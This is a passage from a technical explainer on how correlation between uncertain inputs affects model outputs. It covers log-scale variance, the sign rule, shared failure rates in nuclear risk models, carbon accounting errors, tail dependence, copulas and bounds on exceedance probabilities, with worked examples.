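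Logs are therefore the better choice for positive inputs that are uncertain by large factors. Limpert and Stahel (2011) argue in *Problems with Using the Normal Distribution* that multiplicative causes of variation are generally much more important than additive ones, which would make such inputs common. The choice matters little when the inputs are only slightly uncertain, because a lognormal distribution with a geometric standard deviation below about 1.3 looks almost normal, according to *Analyzing lognormal data*. The natural-unit formulas are still needed when an input can be zero or negative, or when the product is one term in a sum whose variance the analyst wants.

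### Quotients and powers

Many models also divide by an input or raise one to a power. Logs turn the exponents into weights, so for an output X₁^a₁ × X₂^a₂ × … the log variance is

Σ aᵢ²sᵢ² + 2 Σ aᵢaⱼρᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ

where the second sum again runs over every pair. Dividing by an input means giving it an exponent of −1, so a positive correlation between numerator and denominator narrows the result, just as it does for a difference.

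Health risk models often contain a quotient, such as a person's water intake divided by body weight. Suppose water intake has a base-10 log standard deviation of 0.2 and body weight one of 0.1. If they are independent, the log variance of the quotient is 0.05. If heavier people tend to drink more, with a correlation of 0.5 in logs, the variance falls to 0.03, and the 95th percentile of intake per kilogram drops from 2.3 to 1.9 times the median. Smith, Ryan and Evans (1992), in *The Effect of Neglecting Correlations When Propagating Uncertainty*, used error-propagation formulas to work out when health risk analysts can safely ignore a correlation between normal or lognormal inputs.

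An exponent larger than 1 increases both the input's own contribution to the variance and its covariance terms. For example, the volume of a cylindrical tank is proportional to height times diameter squared. If the measurements of height and diameter have independent errors of 1%, the volume has an error of √(1² + 2²) = 2.2%. But if the error comes from a stretched or shrunken tape measure, both lengths are wrong by the same percentage, and the volume has an error of 1 + 2 = 3%. The same tape would give the correct ratio of height to diameter, because the exponents are 1 and −1 and the shared error cancels.

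A programmer can also make a mistake when squaring a diameter. Both factors are the same diameter, so a 1% error in it becomes a 2% error in the square. A program that draws the diameter separately for each factor would treat the errors as independent and give 1.4% instead.

If the exponent is itself uncertain, the log of the output is a product of two uncertain quantities, and the formulas for products in natural units apply to it. Suppose a bacterial colony grows by 0.5 OOM a day (standard deviation 0.1) for 10 days (standard deviation 2). Total growth in OOM is the rate times the number of days. If the two are independent and normal, total growth has a mean of 5 OOM and a standard deviation of 1.43. If they are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5, their covariance is 0.1, which raises the mean to 5.1 OOM, and the standard deviation rises to 1.75. Correlation therefore shifts the centre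 on the log scale as well as widening the distribution, though in this example the 26% increase in the geometric mean is small compared with the extra width.

### Converting between log and natural-unit correlation

All the correlations in the pipeline model are between logs. For jointly lognormal inputs, the conversion to natural units follows from the mean of a product. Since correlation multiplies that mean by exp(ρs₁s₂), the covariance in natural units is E[X]E[Y](exp(ρs₁s₂) − 1). The standard deviation of each input is its mean times √(exp(s²) − 1). Dividing one by the other cancels the means:

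ρ in natural units = (exp(ρs₁s₂) − 1) / √((exp(s₁²) − 1)(exp(s₂²) − 1))

where the ρ on the right is in logs and the standard deviations are in natural logs. *Simulation study to evaluate when Plasmode simulation is superior to parametric simulation* (2023) gives this formula along with its inverse, which finds the log correlation needed to produce a given one in natural units. When both log standard deviations are 1, it reduces to (exp(ρ) − 1)/(e − 1), the form that appears in *Generating correlated random vector by polynomial normal transformation* (2015).

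For log standard deviations of 1 and 2, the denominator is 9.60. The numerator is e² − 1 = 6.39 when ρ = 1 and e⁻² − 1 = −0.86 when ρ = −1, so the correlation in natural units must lie between about −0.09 and 0.67. *Compatibility and attainability of matrices of correlation-based measures of concordance* (2018) explains that perfect negative and perfect positive dependence produce the extremes, so no other joint distribution with these marginals can have a correlation outside that range.

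| Natural-log standard deviations | ρ = −1 in logs | ρ = −0.5 in logs | ρ = 0.5 in logs | ρ = 1 in logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.2 | −0.96 | −0.49 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 and 1 | −0.37 | −0.23 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| 1.15 and 1.15 | −0.27 | −0.18 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.09 | −0.07 | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| 2 and 2 | −0.02 | −0.02 | 0.12 | 1.00 |

The upper limit is below 1 when the spreads differ because the ordinary correlation measures how close the points lie to a straight line. With log standard deviations of 1 and 2 and perfect positive dependence, Y is proportional to X², so the points lie on a curve. The lower limit is weak because a lognormal quantity can be far above its mean but can't fall below zero. A very large positive deviation in one input therefore can't be matched by an equally large negative deviation in the other. *Transforming Gaussian correlations* (2019) also found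 that this lower limit moves closer to zero as the log standard deviation grows.

A correlation in natural units is also hard to estimate from data. Lai, Rayner and Hutchinson (1999), in *Robustness of the sample correlation*, studied pairs of lognormal quantities, for which the sample correlation can be far from the true one because a few very large values dominate the calculation. It is usually better to calculate the correlation from the logs of the data. If only a mean and a standard deviation in natural units are available, the analyst can still recover the log standard deviation from s² = ln(1 + (SD/mean)²), a conversion that *Transformations of summary statistics as input in meta-analysis for linear dose-response models* uses for published nutrition studies. For instance, a mean of 100 with a standard deviation of 100 implies a natural-log standard deviation of 0.83 and a median of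 71.

Entering a correlation measured in logs into a program that expects one in natural units, or the reverse, causes problems. Suppose each pair of factors in the pipeline model has a true correlation of 0.5 in logs, which corresponds to 0.34 in natural units.

| What the analyst enters | Log correlation in the model | 90% interval, in OOM | More than 1,000 times the median | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
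| 0.5 where the program expects logs (correct) | 0.50 | 4.0 | 0.7% | $533 million |
| 0.34 where the program expects logs | 0.34 | 3.7 | 0.4% | $282 million |
| 0.5 where the program expects natural units | 0.65 | 4.3 | 1.1% | $987 million |

Either mistake is easy to overlook because it changes the 90% interval by less than a tenth, but it roughly halves or doubles the expected cost. Confusing a rank correlation with a log correlation is less serious, because the two are close: for jointly lognormal inputs, a log correlation of 0.5 corresponds to a rank correlation of 0.48. Taking logs doesn't change the order of the values, so the rank correlation is the same on both scales.

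With negative correlations, the mistake may make the model impossible. Entering −0.5 in natural units for two of the pipeline factors would require the logarithm of a negative number, since the lowest correlation they can have is −0.27. The R function *get_logNcorr_bounds* calculates this range for each pair so the analyst can check it in advance, but its documentation describes the bounds as only a necessary condition. In the pipeline model, a natural-unit correlation of −0.25 is within the range for each pair but impossible for all three pairs together, because it corresponds to −0.89 in logs and three quantities can't all have pairwise correlations below −0.5. An analyst can catch most of these errors by taking the logs of the simulated draws, computing their correlations and comparing them with the intended ones.

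## How to tell whether a given correlation widens or narrows a model's output

Many models are neither a plain sum nor a plain product. Over a small enough range, though, any smooth model behaves much like a weighted sum, so the variance formula for weighted sums still applies approximately. The weight of each input is the slope of the output in that input: how much the output changes per unit of the input while the others stay at their means. If fᵢ is the slope in input i,

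Var(f) ≈ Σ fᵢ²σᵢ² + 2 Σ fᵢfⱼρᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ

where the second sum runs over every pair. The standard source is the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* by JCGM (2008), a joint committee of international measurement organisations. This is a first-order formula, meaning that it uses the slopes and ignores any curvature.

An analyst can estimate the output's variance without calculus. JCGM suggests running the model with one input a standard deviation above its mean, running it again with that input a standard deviation below, subtracting the second output from the first, and halving the difference. The result is fᵢσᵢ, the input's contribution in the units of the output. The variance is the sum of the squared contributions plus, for each pair of inputs, 2ρ times the product of their contributions.

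### The sign rule

The squared contributions are never negative, so only the covariance terms can narrow the output. A positive correlation between two inputs widens the output if both inputs move it in the same direction (their slopes have the same sign) and narrows it if they move it in opposite directions. A negative correlation does the reverse. *Ignoring correlation in uncertainty and sensitivity analysis in life cycle assessment* (Groen and Heijungs, 2017) shows that predicting whether a correlation will widen or narrow the output takes little data.

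Whether a correlation widens or narrows the output doesn't depend on how the analyst defines an input. Replacing a car's litres per kilometre with kilometres per litre reverses the sign of the slope, but it also reverses the sign of that input's correlations with the other inputs, so the two changes cancel.

For example, an orchard's profit is its crop times the price, minus the harvest cost. The expected profit is $40,000.

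| Input | Mean | Standard deviation | Slope of profit | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crop | 100 tonnes | 20 tonnes | 1,000 | +$20,000 |
| Price per tonne | $1,000 | $150 | 100 | +$15,000 |
| Harvest cost | $60,000 | $15,000 | −1 | −$15,000 |

If the inputs are independent, the standard deviation of profit is √(20² + 15² + 15²) = 29.2, or $29,200. Suppose good weather tends to produce both more apples and better ones, so that crop and price have a correlation of 0.5. Because both raise profit, the standard deviation increases to $33,900. Suppose instead that a bigger crop costs more to pick, so that crop and harvest cost have a correlation of 0.5. Because one raises profit and the other lowers it, the standard deviation falls to $23,500.

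If both correlations are real, their covariance terms cancel and the standard deviation is $29,200 again. Modelling only one of them would make the width wrong by 16% or 20%, which is less accurate than assuming independence.

The size of each covariance term depends on the two inputs' contributions as well as on ρ. *Analytic sensitivity analysis for models with correlated input variables* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2017) uses the example y = 2x₁ + x₂ + x₃, with standard deviations of 1, 1 and 2. Multiplying each coefficient by its input's standard deviation gives contributions of 2, 1 and 2, so the variance of y is 9 + 4ρ₁₂ + 8ρ₁₃ + 4ρ₂₃. An error in ρ₁₃ changes the variance twice as much as the same error in ρ₁₂ or ρ₂₃, so ρ₁₃ is the correlation to estimate most carefully.

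### Where the rule fails

The first-order formula approximates the model near the means of its inputs, which is accurate enough for the orchard. With a correlation of 0.5 between crop and price, the formula gives a standard deviation of $33,900, while an exact calculation for jointly normal inputs gives $34,100.

The formula can be far off when the model is strongly curved over the range of the inputs. For two of the factors in the pipeline model, with a correlation of 0.5 in logs, it predicts that correlation increases the standard deviation of their product by 16% in natural units, when the true standard deviation almost quadruples. The formula gets the direction right, but its estimate of the size is too far off to use. Taking logs solves the problem in this case.

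The rule can't give a direction if the slopes change sign within the range of the inputs. Suppose a company's euro balance is as likely to be a debt as a deposit, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of €1 million, and the exchange rate will change by an amount with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $0.10 per euro. The gain in dollars is the balance times the change. Both slopes are zero at the means, so the formula gives a variance of zero whatever the correlation. If the balance and the change are jointly normal, the true standard deviation of the gain is $100,000 under independence and $112,000 at a correlation of either 0.5 or −0.5. JCGM gives second-order terms to add for strongly nonlinear models, and adding them here gives exactly $100,000 when the inputs are independent and normal.

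Thresholds can reverse the sign rule. A contractor will earn a $1 million bonus only if two jobs both finish on time, and each has an 80% chance of doing so. If the jobs are independent, the chance of the bonus is 64% and the standard deviation of the payment is $480,000. If they are perfectly positively dependent, the chance rises to 80% and the standard deviation falls to $400,000. Under the sign rule, the result should have widened, because finishing either job faster never reduces the payment. If each job had only a 30% chance, the same change in dependence would raise the standard deviation from $286,000 to $458,000.

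The safest test is to run the full model with and without the correlation and compare the results. The sign rule is still worth applying first, because if the results contradict it, either the model is strongly nonlinear or someone entered a correlation with the wrong sign.

### Correlation also moves the mean

Correlation never changes the mean of a sum, but it usually changes the mean of anything more complicated. Zhu and colleagues derive the mean as a series in which the leading terms are

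E[f] ≈ f(means) + ½ Σ fᵢᵢσᵢ² + Σ fᵢⱼρᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ

Here fᵢᵢ measures the curvature of the output in one input, and its term is the same whether or not the inputs are correlated. The last sum runs over pairs of inputs, and fᵢⱼ is the cross-derivative, which measures how much the slope in one input changes as the other increases. Each correlated pair therefore moves the mean by roughly its cross-derivative times its covariance.

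In the orchard model, the cross-derivative for crop and price is 1, because each extra dollar on the price makes an extra tonne worth one dollar more. Their covariance is 0.5 × 20 × 150 = 1,500, so the expected profit rises from $40,000 to $41,500. The cross-derivative for crop and harvest cost is zero, because the model subtracts the cost. Correlation between those two narrows the distribution of profit without changing its mean.

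Four runs of the model are enough to estimate the shift. Profit is $78,000 when crop and price are both one standard deviation above their means, and $8,000 when both are one standard deviation below. The two mixed cases, with one input high and the other low, give $42,000 and $32,000. Adding the first two results, subtracting the two mixed ones and dividing by 4 gives $3,000. Multiplying that by the correlation of 0.5 gives the $1,500 shift.

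Positive correlation between two inputs raises the mean of the output if a high value of one input increases the effect of the other, and lowers it if a high value reduces that effect.

### Maxima and minima

A project with two steps that different teams carry out at the same time finishes when the later step does. A delay in one step matters less when the other is very late, so positive correlation between the two delays should lower the project's expected delay.

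Suppose each step's delay in weeks, compared with its schedule, follows a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and the two are jointly normal with correlation ρ. The later of the two is their average plus half the gap between them:

max(X, Y) = (X + Y)/2 + |X − Y|/2

The first part has a mean of zero. The difference X − Y is normal with a variance of 2 − 2ρ, and the absolute value of a normal quantity with mean zero averages √(2/π) times that quantity's standard deviation. The mean of the maximum is therefore √((1 − ρ)/π).

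The maximum and the minimum are X and Y in some order, so their squares add up to X² + Y², which averages 2. By symmetry the two squares have the same average, so each averages 1. Subtracting the square of the mean gives a variance of 1 − (1 − ρ)/π.

| Delay of the later step, in weeks | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Variance | 0.68 | 0.84 | 1 |
| 5th percentile | −0.76 | −1.10 | −1.64 |
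| 95th percentile | 1.95 | 1.92 | 1.64 |
| Probability that neither step is late | 25% | 33% | 50% |

At ρ = 0.5 the variance is 23% higher than under independence, but the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles widens only at the early end, and the 95th percentile falls slightly. If the two steps came one after the other instead, the same correlation would raise the 95th percentile of the total delay from 2.3 to 2.8 weeks. Someone who worries mainly about finishing very late therefore needs to know how the steps are connected before deciding whether correlation increases that risk.

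The first-order formula is hard to apply here because the maximum has a kink where the two delays are equal, which is the case at their means. Running the model with each delay a standard deviation up and down still gives each step a contribution of 0.5. The resulting variances are 0.50 without the correlation and 0.75 with it, compared with actual values of 0.68 and 0.84. The estimate is therefore right that the correlation widens the output, but wrong about the size of both variances.

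The formulas above need equal means and equal spreads. *Exact Distribution of the Max/Min of Two Gaussian Random Variables* (Nadarajah and Kotz, 2008) notes that statisticians have long had simple exact expressions for the general case, but that recent work on computer chip timing had apparently used only approximations.

The smaller of X and Y is minus the larger of −X and −Y, so the results for the minimum follow from those for the maximum. As ρ rises from 0 to 0.5, the minimum's mean rises from −0.56 to −0.40, and its variance rises from 0.68 to 0.84, as the maximum's does. If a company orders the same part from two suppliers and uses whichever arrives first, its waiting time is the minimum of the two delivery times. Positive correlation between those times makes the expected arrival later, so the second order saves less time than it would if the suppliers were independent.

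### One unknown used more than once

Sometimes a model uses the same unknown quantity in several places. If the program draws a new value for each use, it treats the uses as uncorrelated, when their true correlation is 1. By the sign rule, the result will usually be too narrow if all the uses move the output in the same direction, and too wide if they move it in opposite directions. The squared diameter of the tank was a simple case. In larger models the repetition is harder to see because the uses have different names.

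In an example from JCGM, a laboratory calibrates ten resistors, each nominally 1,000 ohms, against the same reference resistor and then connects them in series. The reference has a standard uncertainty of 0.1 ohms, and the comparisons add almost no uncertainty. If the reference is off, all ten are off by the same amount, so the total has an uncertainty of 10 × 0.1 = 1 ohm. Treating the ten calibrations as independent would give 0.32 ohms.

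The remedy is to make the shared unknown a separate input and draw it once per run. If a laboratory uses one thermometer for two temperature corrections, JCGM recommends entering the uncorrected quantities and the thermometer's calibration separately, which removes the correlation between the two inputs. In some models it is easier to replace one of two correlated inputs with the difference between them. A calibration example published by ISO, the international standards organisation, compares a length gauge with a reference gauge. The gauges' temperatures are correlated, so the example uses one gauge's temperature and the difference between the two, and treats these inputs as uncorrelated.

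The same mistake can occur over time, for instance when a forecast draws a new growth rate each year even though an error in the rate would persist.

### Shared failure rates in nuclear risk models

Apostolakis and Kaplan described this problem for nuclear risk assessments in 1981. Take two redundant valves of the same type, where the system fails only if both fail to open. Engineers estimate the probability λ that such a valve fails from the records of similar valves, so their uncertainty about λ is the same for both. If they knew λ, and nothing else connected the valves, the probability that both fail would be λ². Since they don't, the mean probability is the average of λ² over its distribution:

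E[λ²] = E[λ]² + Var(λ)

A model that draws λ separately for each valve gives only the first term and leaves out the variance of λ. That variance equals the mean shift described earlier, because the cross-derivative of a product is 1 and the covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance.

The error can be large because failure rates are often very uncertain. Suppose λ is lognormal with a median of 1 in 1,000 and a 95th percentile ten times as high. The standard deviation of ln λ is then ln(10)/1.645 = 1.40. The mean probability that both valves fail is about 50 in a million, but a model that draws λ separately for each valve would give 7 in a million. The ratio is exp(1.40²), or about seven. If the 95th percentile were only three times the median, the ratio would be 1.6. With the original uncertainty and three redundant valves instead of two, it would be about 360. Drawing the failure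 rate separately for each part therefore makes redundancy look much more effective than it is.

The correlation comes entirely from what the engineers don't know, so it can arise even if the valves don't physically influence each other. Nuclear analysts call it the state-of-knowledge correlation. It differs from a common-cause failure, in which a single event such as a flood disables several parts. In *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017) warn that accounting for one does not account for the other, so a risk model should include both.

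Using Apostolakis and Kaplan's data for two valves, Drouin and colleagues calculate that separate draws understate the mean probability of system failure by a factor of 2.7 and the variance of that probability by a factor of about 50. The error in the mean matters more to the regulator because most of its acceptance guidelines apply to the mean.

Under their guidance, analysts group all the failure events whose probabilities come from the same data, draw one value per run, and use it for every event in the group. If the failure probabilities for two subgroups of valves come from different data, the correlation applies within each subgroup but not between them. When the correlation matters in the significant accident sequences, the analyst has to include it even if the model otherwise meets only the least demanding level of the industry standard. Finding out whether it matters can take as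 much work as including it. For older models that left it out, EPRI, the power industry's research institute, offers alternatives in its guidelines, such as comparison with a similar plant, but acknowledges the difficulties.

Correcting the final simulation for correlation may not be enough. A plant model can contain an enormous number of failure combinations, so analysts commonly discard those below a cutoff frequency, such as one in a billion per year. If they assume independence and calculate a combination's frequency as half the cutoff, but the true frequency is seven times the calculated value, they will wrongly discard it. Drouin and colleagues expect this to matter more for future plants, whose calculated risks should be lower, but the effect shrinks as plants collect separate data for different types of component.

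### The same error in carbon accounting

Countries that seek payments for reducing emissions from deforestation have to report how uncertain their estimates are, and high uncertainty can cut the payment by up to 15%. This gives them a financial reason not to question an assumption that narrows the range of results.

Ivory Coast's reference level, discussed by Pu, Campbell and colleagues in *How to Avoid Errors in Error Propagation*, combined two forest types with uncertainties of 19% and 24%. Assuming independence gave a combined uncertainty of 15%, lower than either. With perfect positive dependence, it would have been 21%. The true figure depends on how much of the error the forest types share, for example because both estimates use the same wood densities or the same equations for converting tree diameter to mass.

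Splitting a forest into more categories narrows the calculated uncertainty, just as splitting a cost estimate into more items does. Pu and colleagues calculate that if the rainforest were divided into ten categories, each still uncertain by 19%, the independence formula would give a combined uncertainty of 6%. With a million categories, it would give 0.02%.

They also describe Monte Carlo versions of the mistake, including some they have made themselves. One is to draw a new value for a watershed's area for every day of stream measurements, even though the watershed has only one area. Another is to draw the error in the diameter-to-mass equation separately for each tree. If the equation underestimates average biomass, it does so for all the trees, so the simulation should draw that error once per run. But each diameter measurement has its own error, so the simulation should draw those errors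 separately for every tree.

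## Why the tails need more than a correlation coefficient

The variance formulas support the claim that positive correlation makes extreme results more likely by widening the whole distribution of a model's output. When people say that positive correlation fattens the tails, as they often do, they may mean this, or they may mean that the distribution changes shape so that more of its results lie many standard deviations from the mean. The formulas don't support that second claim.

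When inputs are jointly normal, positive correlation widens the distribution of their total but doesn't change its shape. For example, the total of ten such inputs, each with a standard deviation of 1, has a standard deviation of 3.2 if they are independent and 5.3 if every pair has a correlation of 0.2. The chance of a total more than 10 above its mean rises from 0.08% to 2.9%. But the total is normal in both cases, so the chance that it lands more than three of its own standard deviations above the mean stays at 0.13%.

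Kurtosis, a common measure of tail shape, is the average fourth power of the deviation from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. The fourth power gives results far from the mean a great deal of weight. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, and "excess kurtosis" is the amount above 3. The table compares totals of ten identical inputs. In every row, perfect positive dependence makes the total 3.16 times as wide as it is under independence.

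| Shape of each input | Kurtosis of the total, independent | Kurtosis, perfect positive | More than 3 standard deviations above the mean, independent | Same, perfect positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 | 3 | 0.13% | 0.13% |
| Uniform (flat) | 2.88 | 1.8 | 0.09% | 0% |
| Exponential | 3.6 | 9 | 0.67% | 1.8% |

If ten tasks each take between 0 and 10 days, with every value equally likely, the chance that they take more than 80 days in total is 0.03% under independence and 20% under perfect positive dependence. Yet perfect dependence makes the tails of the total thinner relative to its standard deviation. All ten tasks then take the same time, so every total from 0 to 100 days is equally likely, and the maximum is only 1.73 standard deviations above the mean.

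The exponential distribution, often used for waiting times, has a long right tail and a skewness of 2. Skewness measures lopsidedness and is zero for a symmetric distribution. When ten waits are independent, a very long one usually occurs alongside nine ordinary ones, and the skewness of the total falls to 0.63. Under perfect positive dependence, all ten are long together and the total's skewness stays at 2. Dependence here gives the total heavier tails as well as a wider spread.

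The shape of the total's distribution matters whenever someone converts its standard deviation into a percentile. *Explicit Finite-Sum Tail Risk Measures for Hierarchical Market--Credit Copula Aggregation* (2026) gives the usual normal approximation, which puts the 99th percentile of a total 2.33 standard deviations above its mean, but limits its use to cases where the dependence justifies it. Under perfect positive dependence, the correct multiple would be 1.7 for the uniform inputs and 3.6 for the exponential ones.

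### Uncorrelated inputs that are extreme together

The distribution of a sum can change shape even when the correlation between the inputs is zero. Student's t distribution is bell-shaped like the normal but has heavier tails, and a parameter called the degrees of freedom controls how heavy they are. One can generate a t-distributed quantity by multiplying a normal draw by a random scale factor that is occasionally large.

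Suppose two inputs, X and Y, each follow a t distribution with five degrees of freedom. If each has its own scale factor, they are independent. If they share one scale factor but have separate normal draws, they are jointly t and still uncorrelated, because the sign of one has no bearing on the sign of the other. But their sizes are related, and the correlation between X² and Y² is 0.25. Similarly, a turbulent day on the stock market can make two unrelated shares both more likely to move a lot, but not more likely to move in the same direction.

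The variance of X + Y is 3.33 whether the inputs are independent or jointly t, but the kurtosis differs. Calculating it requires the average of (X + Y)⁴, which can be expanded and averaged term by term. X⁴ and Y⁴ average 25 each, the terms with odd powers average to zero, and the remaining term is 6X²Y². The average of X²Y² is 2.8 if the inputs are independent and 8.3 if they are jointly t, because jointly t inputs share a scale factor. The average of (X + Y)⁴ is therefore 66.7 for the independent inputs and 100 for the jointly t ones. Dividing by 3.33² gives a kurtosis of 6 and 9, or an excess kurtosis of 3 and 6.

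The shared scale factor makes the inputs dependent in a way that their correlation does not show. It raises the chance that the sum is more than four standard deviations above its mean from 0.11% under independence to 0.18%. The ratio between the two chances approaches 2.8 as the threshold rises.

Zero correlation implies independence when the inputs are jointly normal. Normal marginals alone are not enough, as Ferson and colleagues point out, because two normal inputs can have a joint distribution that is not normal.

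### Tail dependence

Two rivers feed a reservoir. Each river's yearly inflow is normal with a standard deviation of 10 million cubic metres, and the inflows have a correlation of 0.5. One analyst assumes that they are jointly normal. Another assumes that in half of all years a single weather system puts both rivers at the same percentile, and that in the other half the rivers are independent. Both models have the same marginals, the same correlation and the same standard deviation for the total, 17.3 million. They differ in how often the rivers are extreme together:

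| If one river is in its highest | 5% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the other is too, if independent | 5% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Jointly normal, correlation 0.5 | 24% | 13% | 5.4% | 2.3% |
| Shared weather in half of all years | 53% | 51% | 50% | 50% |

As the cut-off becomes more extreme, each row approaches a limit called the coefficient of upper tail dependence. It is 0 for the jointly normal rivers and 0.5 for the rivers with shared weather. *Testing the Gaussian Copula Hypothesis for Financial Assets Dependences* notes that the coefficient depends only on the copula, not on the marginals. If both analysts replaced the normal inflows with lognormal ones and kept their copulas, the table would stay the same.

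The models nearly agree on the chance that total inflow will exceed its mean by 20 million cubic metres, which is 12.4% in the jointly normal model and 11.9% in the shared-weather model. An excess of more than 60 million, which might overtop the dam, occurs in about one year in 3,800 in the jointly normal model and about one in 1,500 in the shared-weather model.

The Gaussian copula, which carries the dependence of a joint normal distribution, has a tail dependence coefficient of zero for every correlation below 1. Even so, in the last column of the table, the jointly normal model makes joint extremes more than 200 times as likely as they would be under independence. *Value-at-Risk Diversification of α-stable Risks* (2017) lists the Student-t, Gumbel and Clayton copulas among those with tail dependence. A t copula with five degrees of freedom has a coefficient of 0.21 at a correlation of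 0.5, and of 0.05 even at a correlation of zero.

Modelers can easily choose a copula without realizing it. In *On Modeling Correlated Random Variables in Risk Assessment*, Haas (1999) observed that most risk models generated correlated draws with Iman and Conover's method, and compared this method with explicit copulas. He found that the choice could substantially change the output, and attributed this to differences in the inputs' higher-order joint moments, such as the average of X²Y² in the Student-t example.

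Ferson and colleagues illustrate the same point by adding a normal input to a uniform one under three families of copula. All three families include perfect positive and perfect negative dependence, so they give the same results at those extremes. Between the extremes, the distributions of the sum have markedly different shapes. Changing the strength of the dependence also moves the median of the sum under the Clayton copula, but not under the Frank copula.

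Analysts can seldom tell from data which copula is right, because the evidence has to come from joint extremes, which are rare. In fifty years of records, a given river is in its top 1% for half a year on average. An analyst who has measured a correlation of 0.5 still has to choose a copula, and usually has to justify the choice by explaining what could push both inputs to an extreme at once.

### The worst case for a product of two lognormals

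An analyst who can't defend any particular copula can still calculate how large an exceedance probability could be. An example in Ferson's *What Monte Carlo Methods Cannot Do* (1996) multiplies two lognormal quantities, A with a median of 2 and a coefficient of variation of 0.1, and B with a median of 5 and a coefficient of variation of 0.2. The analyst wants to know how often AB exceeds 14. The figures below, except for the last row, follow from the log-space variance formula.

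| Dependence between A and B | Chance that AB exceeds 14 |
|---|---|
| Perfect negative | 0.03% |
| Independent | 6.5% |
| Jointly lognormal, correlation of 0.3 in logs | 8.7% |
| Perfect positive | 12.9% |
| Highest possible under any dependence | 24% |

Ferson describes the chance under strong positive dependence as about twice the 6.5%, and gives the full range as zero to 25%.

If A is at most 2.32 and B is at most 6.03, their product is at most 14. So AB can exceed 14 only if A is above 2.32, which has a probability of 6.8%, or B is above 6.03, which has a probability of 17.2%. Whatever the dependence between A and B, the chance that at least one of these happens is no more than the sum of their separate chances, by an inequality that Fréchet published in 1935. The chance that AB exceeds 14 is therefore at most 24%.

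Any two cut-offs that multiply to 14 give a valid limit, but most are less useful. Cut-offs of 2 and 7 give 54%. The best limit comes from the pair of cut-offs with the lowest total. For a sum, the cut-offs have to add up to the threshold z instead:

highest possible P(X + Y > z) = the minimum, over all x + y = z, of P(X > x) + P(Y > y)

with a ceiling of 100%. Kolmogorov had asked how far the distribution of a sum can vary when only the marginals are known, and Makarov answered the question in 1981. According to Ferson and colleagues, Frank, Nelsen and Schweizer extended the result in 1987 to other increasing functions, such as products of positive quantities, and Williamson and Downs turned it into practical algorithms in 1990. These limits are the best possible, in the sense that nobody could tighten them without ruling out some joint distribution that fits the marginals.

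### Why perfect dependence is not always the worst case

The highest possible chance in Ferson's example is almost twice the chance under perfect positive dependence. This is surprising at first, because perfect positive dependence gives a sum, or a product of positive inputs, its largest possible variance. The five draws from the building project show how it can happen. On the right, the three longest construction times are in reverse order:

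| Design | Construction, sorted together | Total | Construction, top three reversed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| 12 | 25 | 37 | 25 | 37 |
| 14 | 30 | 44 | 40 | 54 |
| 16 | 35 | 51 | 35 | 51 |
| 18 | 40 | 58 | 30 | 48 |
| **Standard deviation:** 2.8 | 7.1 | 9.9 | 7.1 | 9.1 |

Reversing them lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.6 and the standard deviation from 9.9 to 9.1 weeks, but it raises the chance of more than 47 weeks from 40% to 60%. When both columns are in the same order, the longest design stage meets the longest construction stage. That project takes 58 weeks, 11 over the threshold, while another takes only 44. The reversed order spreads the long stages more evenly, so three projects exceed the threshold instead of two, but by smaller margins.

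The same arrangement produces the 24% in Ferson's example. Pairing the highest 24% of A's values with the highest 24% of B's in opposite order makes all of those products at least 14. With the full ranges of the building project, the chance of exceeding 56.5 weeks could be as high as 20%, compared with 14% under perfect positive dependence.

Perfect positive dependence is still the worst case for the average overshoot, which is the average amount by which totals exceed the threshold, counting totals below it as zero. With a threshold of 47 weeks, the average overshoot is 3.0 weeks when both columns are in the same order and 2.4 weeks when the top three are reversed. Perfect positive dependence is therefore the most expensive pairing for a client who pays for each week of delay, but not for one who pays a fixed fine for passing week 47.

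In each trial of a simulation, some analysts set every input that raises the output to the same percentile and every input that lowers it to the opposite one. Ferson and colleagues call this dispersive Monte Carlo. In their example, a quotient with four inputs, it raises the standard deviation from 2.4 to 7.7 and more than doubles the 90th percentile, which was about 6 under independence. They consider the method reasonable for many practical problems but object to authors who seem to treat its result as an upper bound on the unknown distribution.

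### What varying the correlation leaves out

When analysts don't know a correlation, they often run the model with several values, perhaps from −1 to 1, and report the range of results. Bukowski and colleagues, among others, suggested this. Ferson and Hajagos (2006) explain in *Varying correlation coefficients can underestimate uncertainty in probabilistic models* that even covering every value from −1 to 1 can't show the full range of possible results, because it leaves out nonlinear dependence.

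In an example from Ferson and colleagues, a model adds two inputs that each take any value between 2 and 13 with equal probability. If the analyst varies the correlation using an ordinary Gaussian copula, the chance of a sum above 22 peaks at 18%, when the correlation is 1. The maximum across all possible joint distributions of the two inputs is 36%. The gap is even larger in the middle of the distribution. With the Gaussian copula, the chance of a sum above 15, the mean, stays at 50% for every correlation above −1, but other joint distributions could make it almost anything from 0 to 100%.

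Knowing the correlation exactly doesn't help much either. The ten pairings of the two uncorrelated whole-number inputs from 1 to 25 gave chances of up to almost 30% for a sum below 14. Ferson and colleagues calculated that the chance could be as high as 40%. In the tails, the limits for a correlation of zero were no narrower than those for completely unknown dependence, and the limits for a correlation of 0.5 were barely narrower. The closer a correlation is to zero, the more kinds of dependence are compatible with it.

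An analyst may be willing to assume positive quadrant dependence, which means that for any pair of cut-offs, both inputs fall below their cut-offs at least as often as they would if they were independent. In Ferson's example, this assumption narrows the range for the chance that AB exceeds 14 from between 0 and 24% to between 2.3% and 22.8%. A high correlation isn't enough to justify the assumption, because even a correlation of 0.999 doesn't guarantee positive quadrant dependence.

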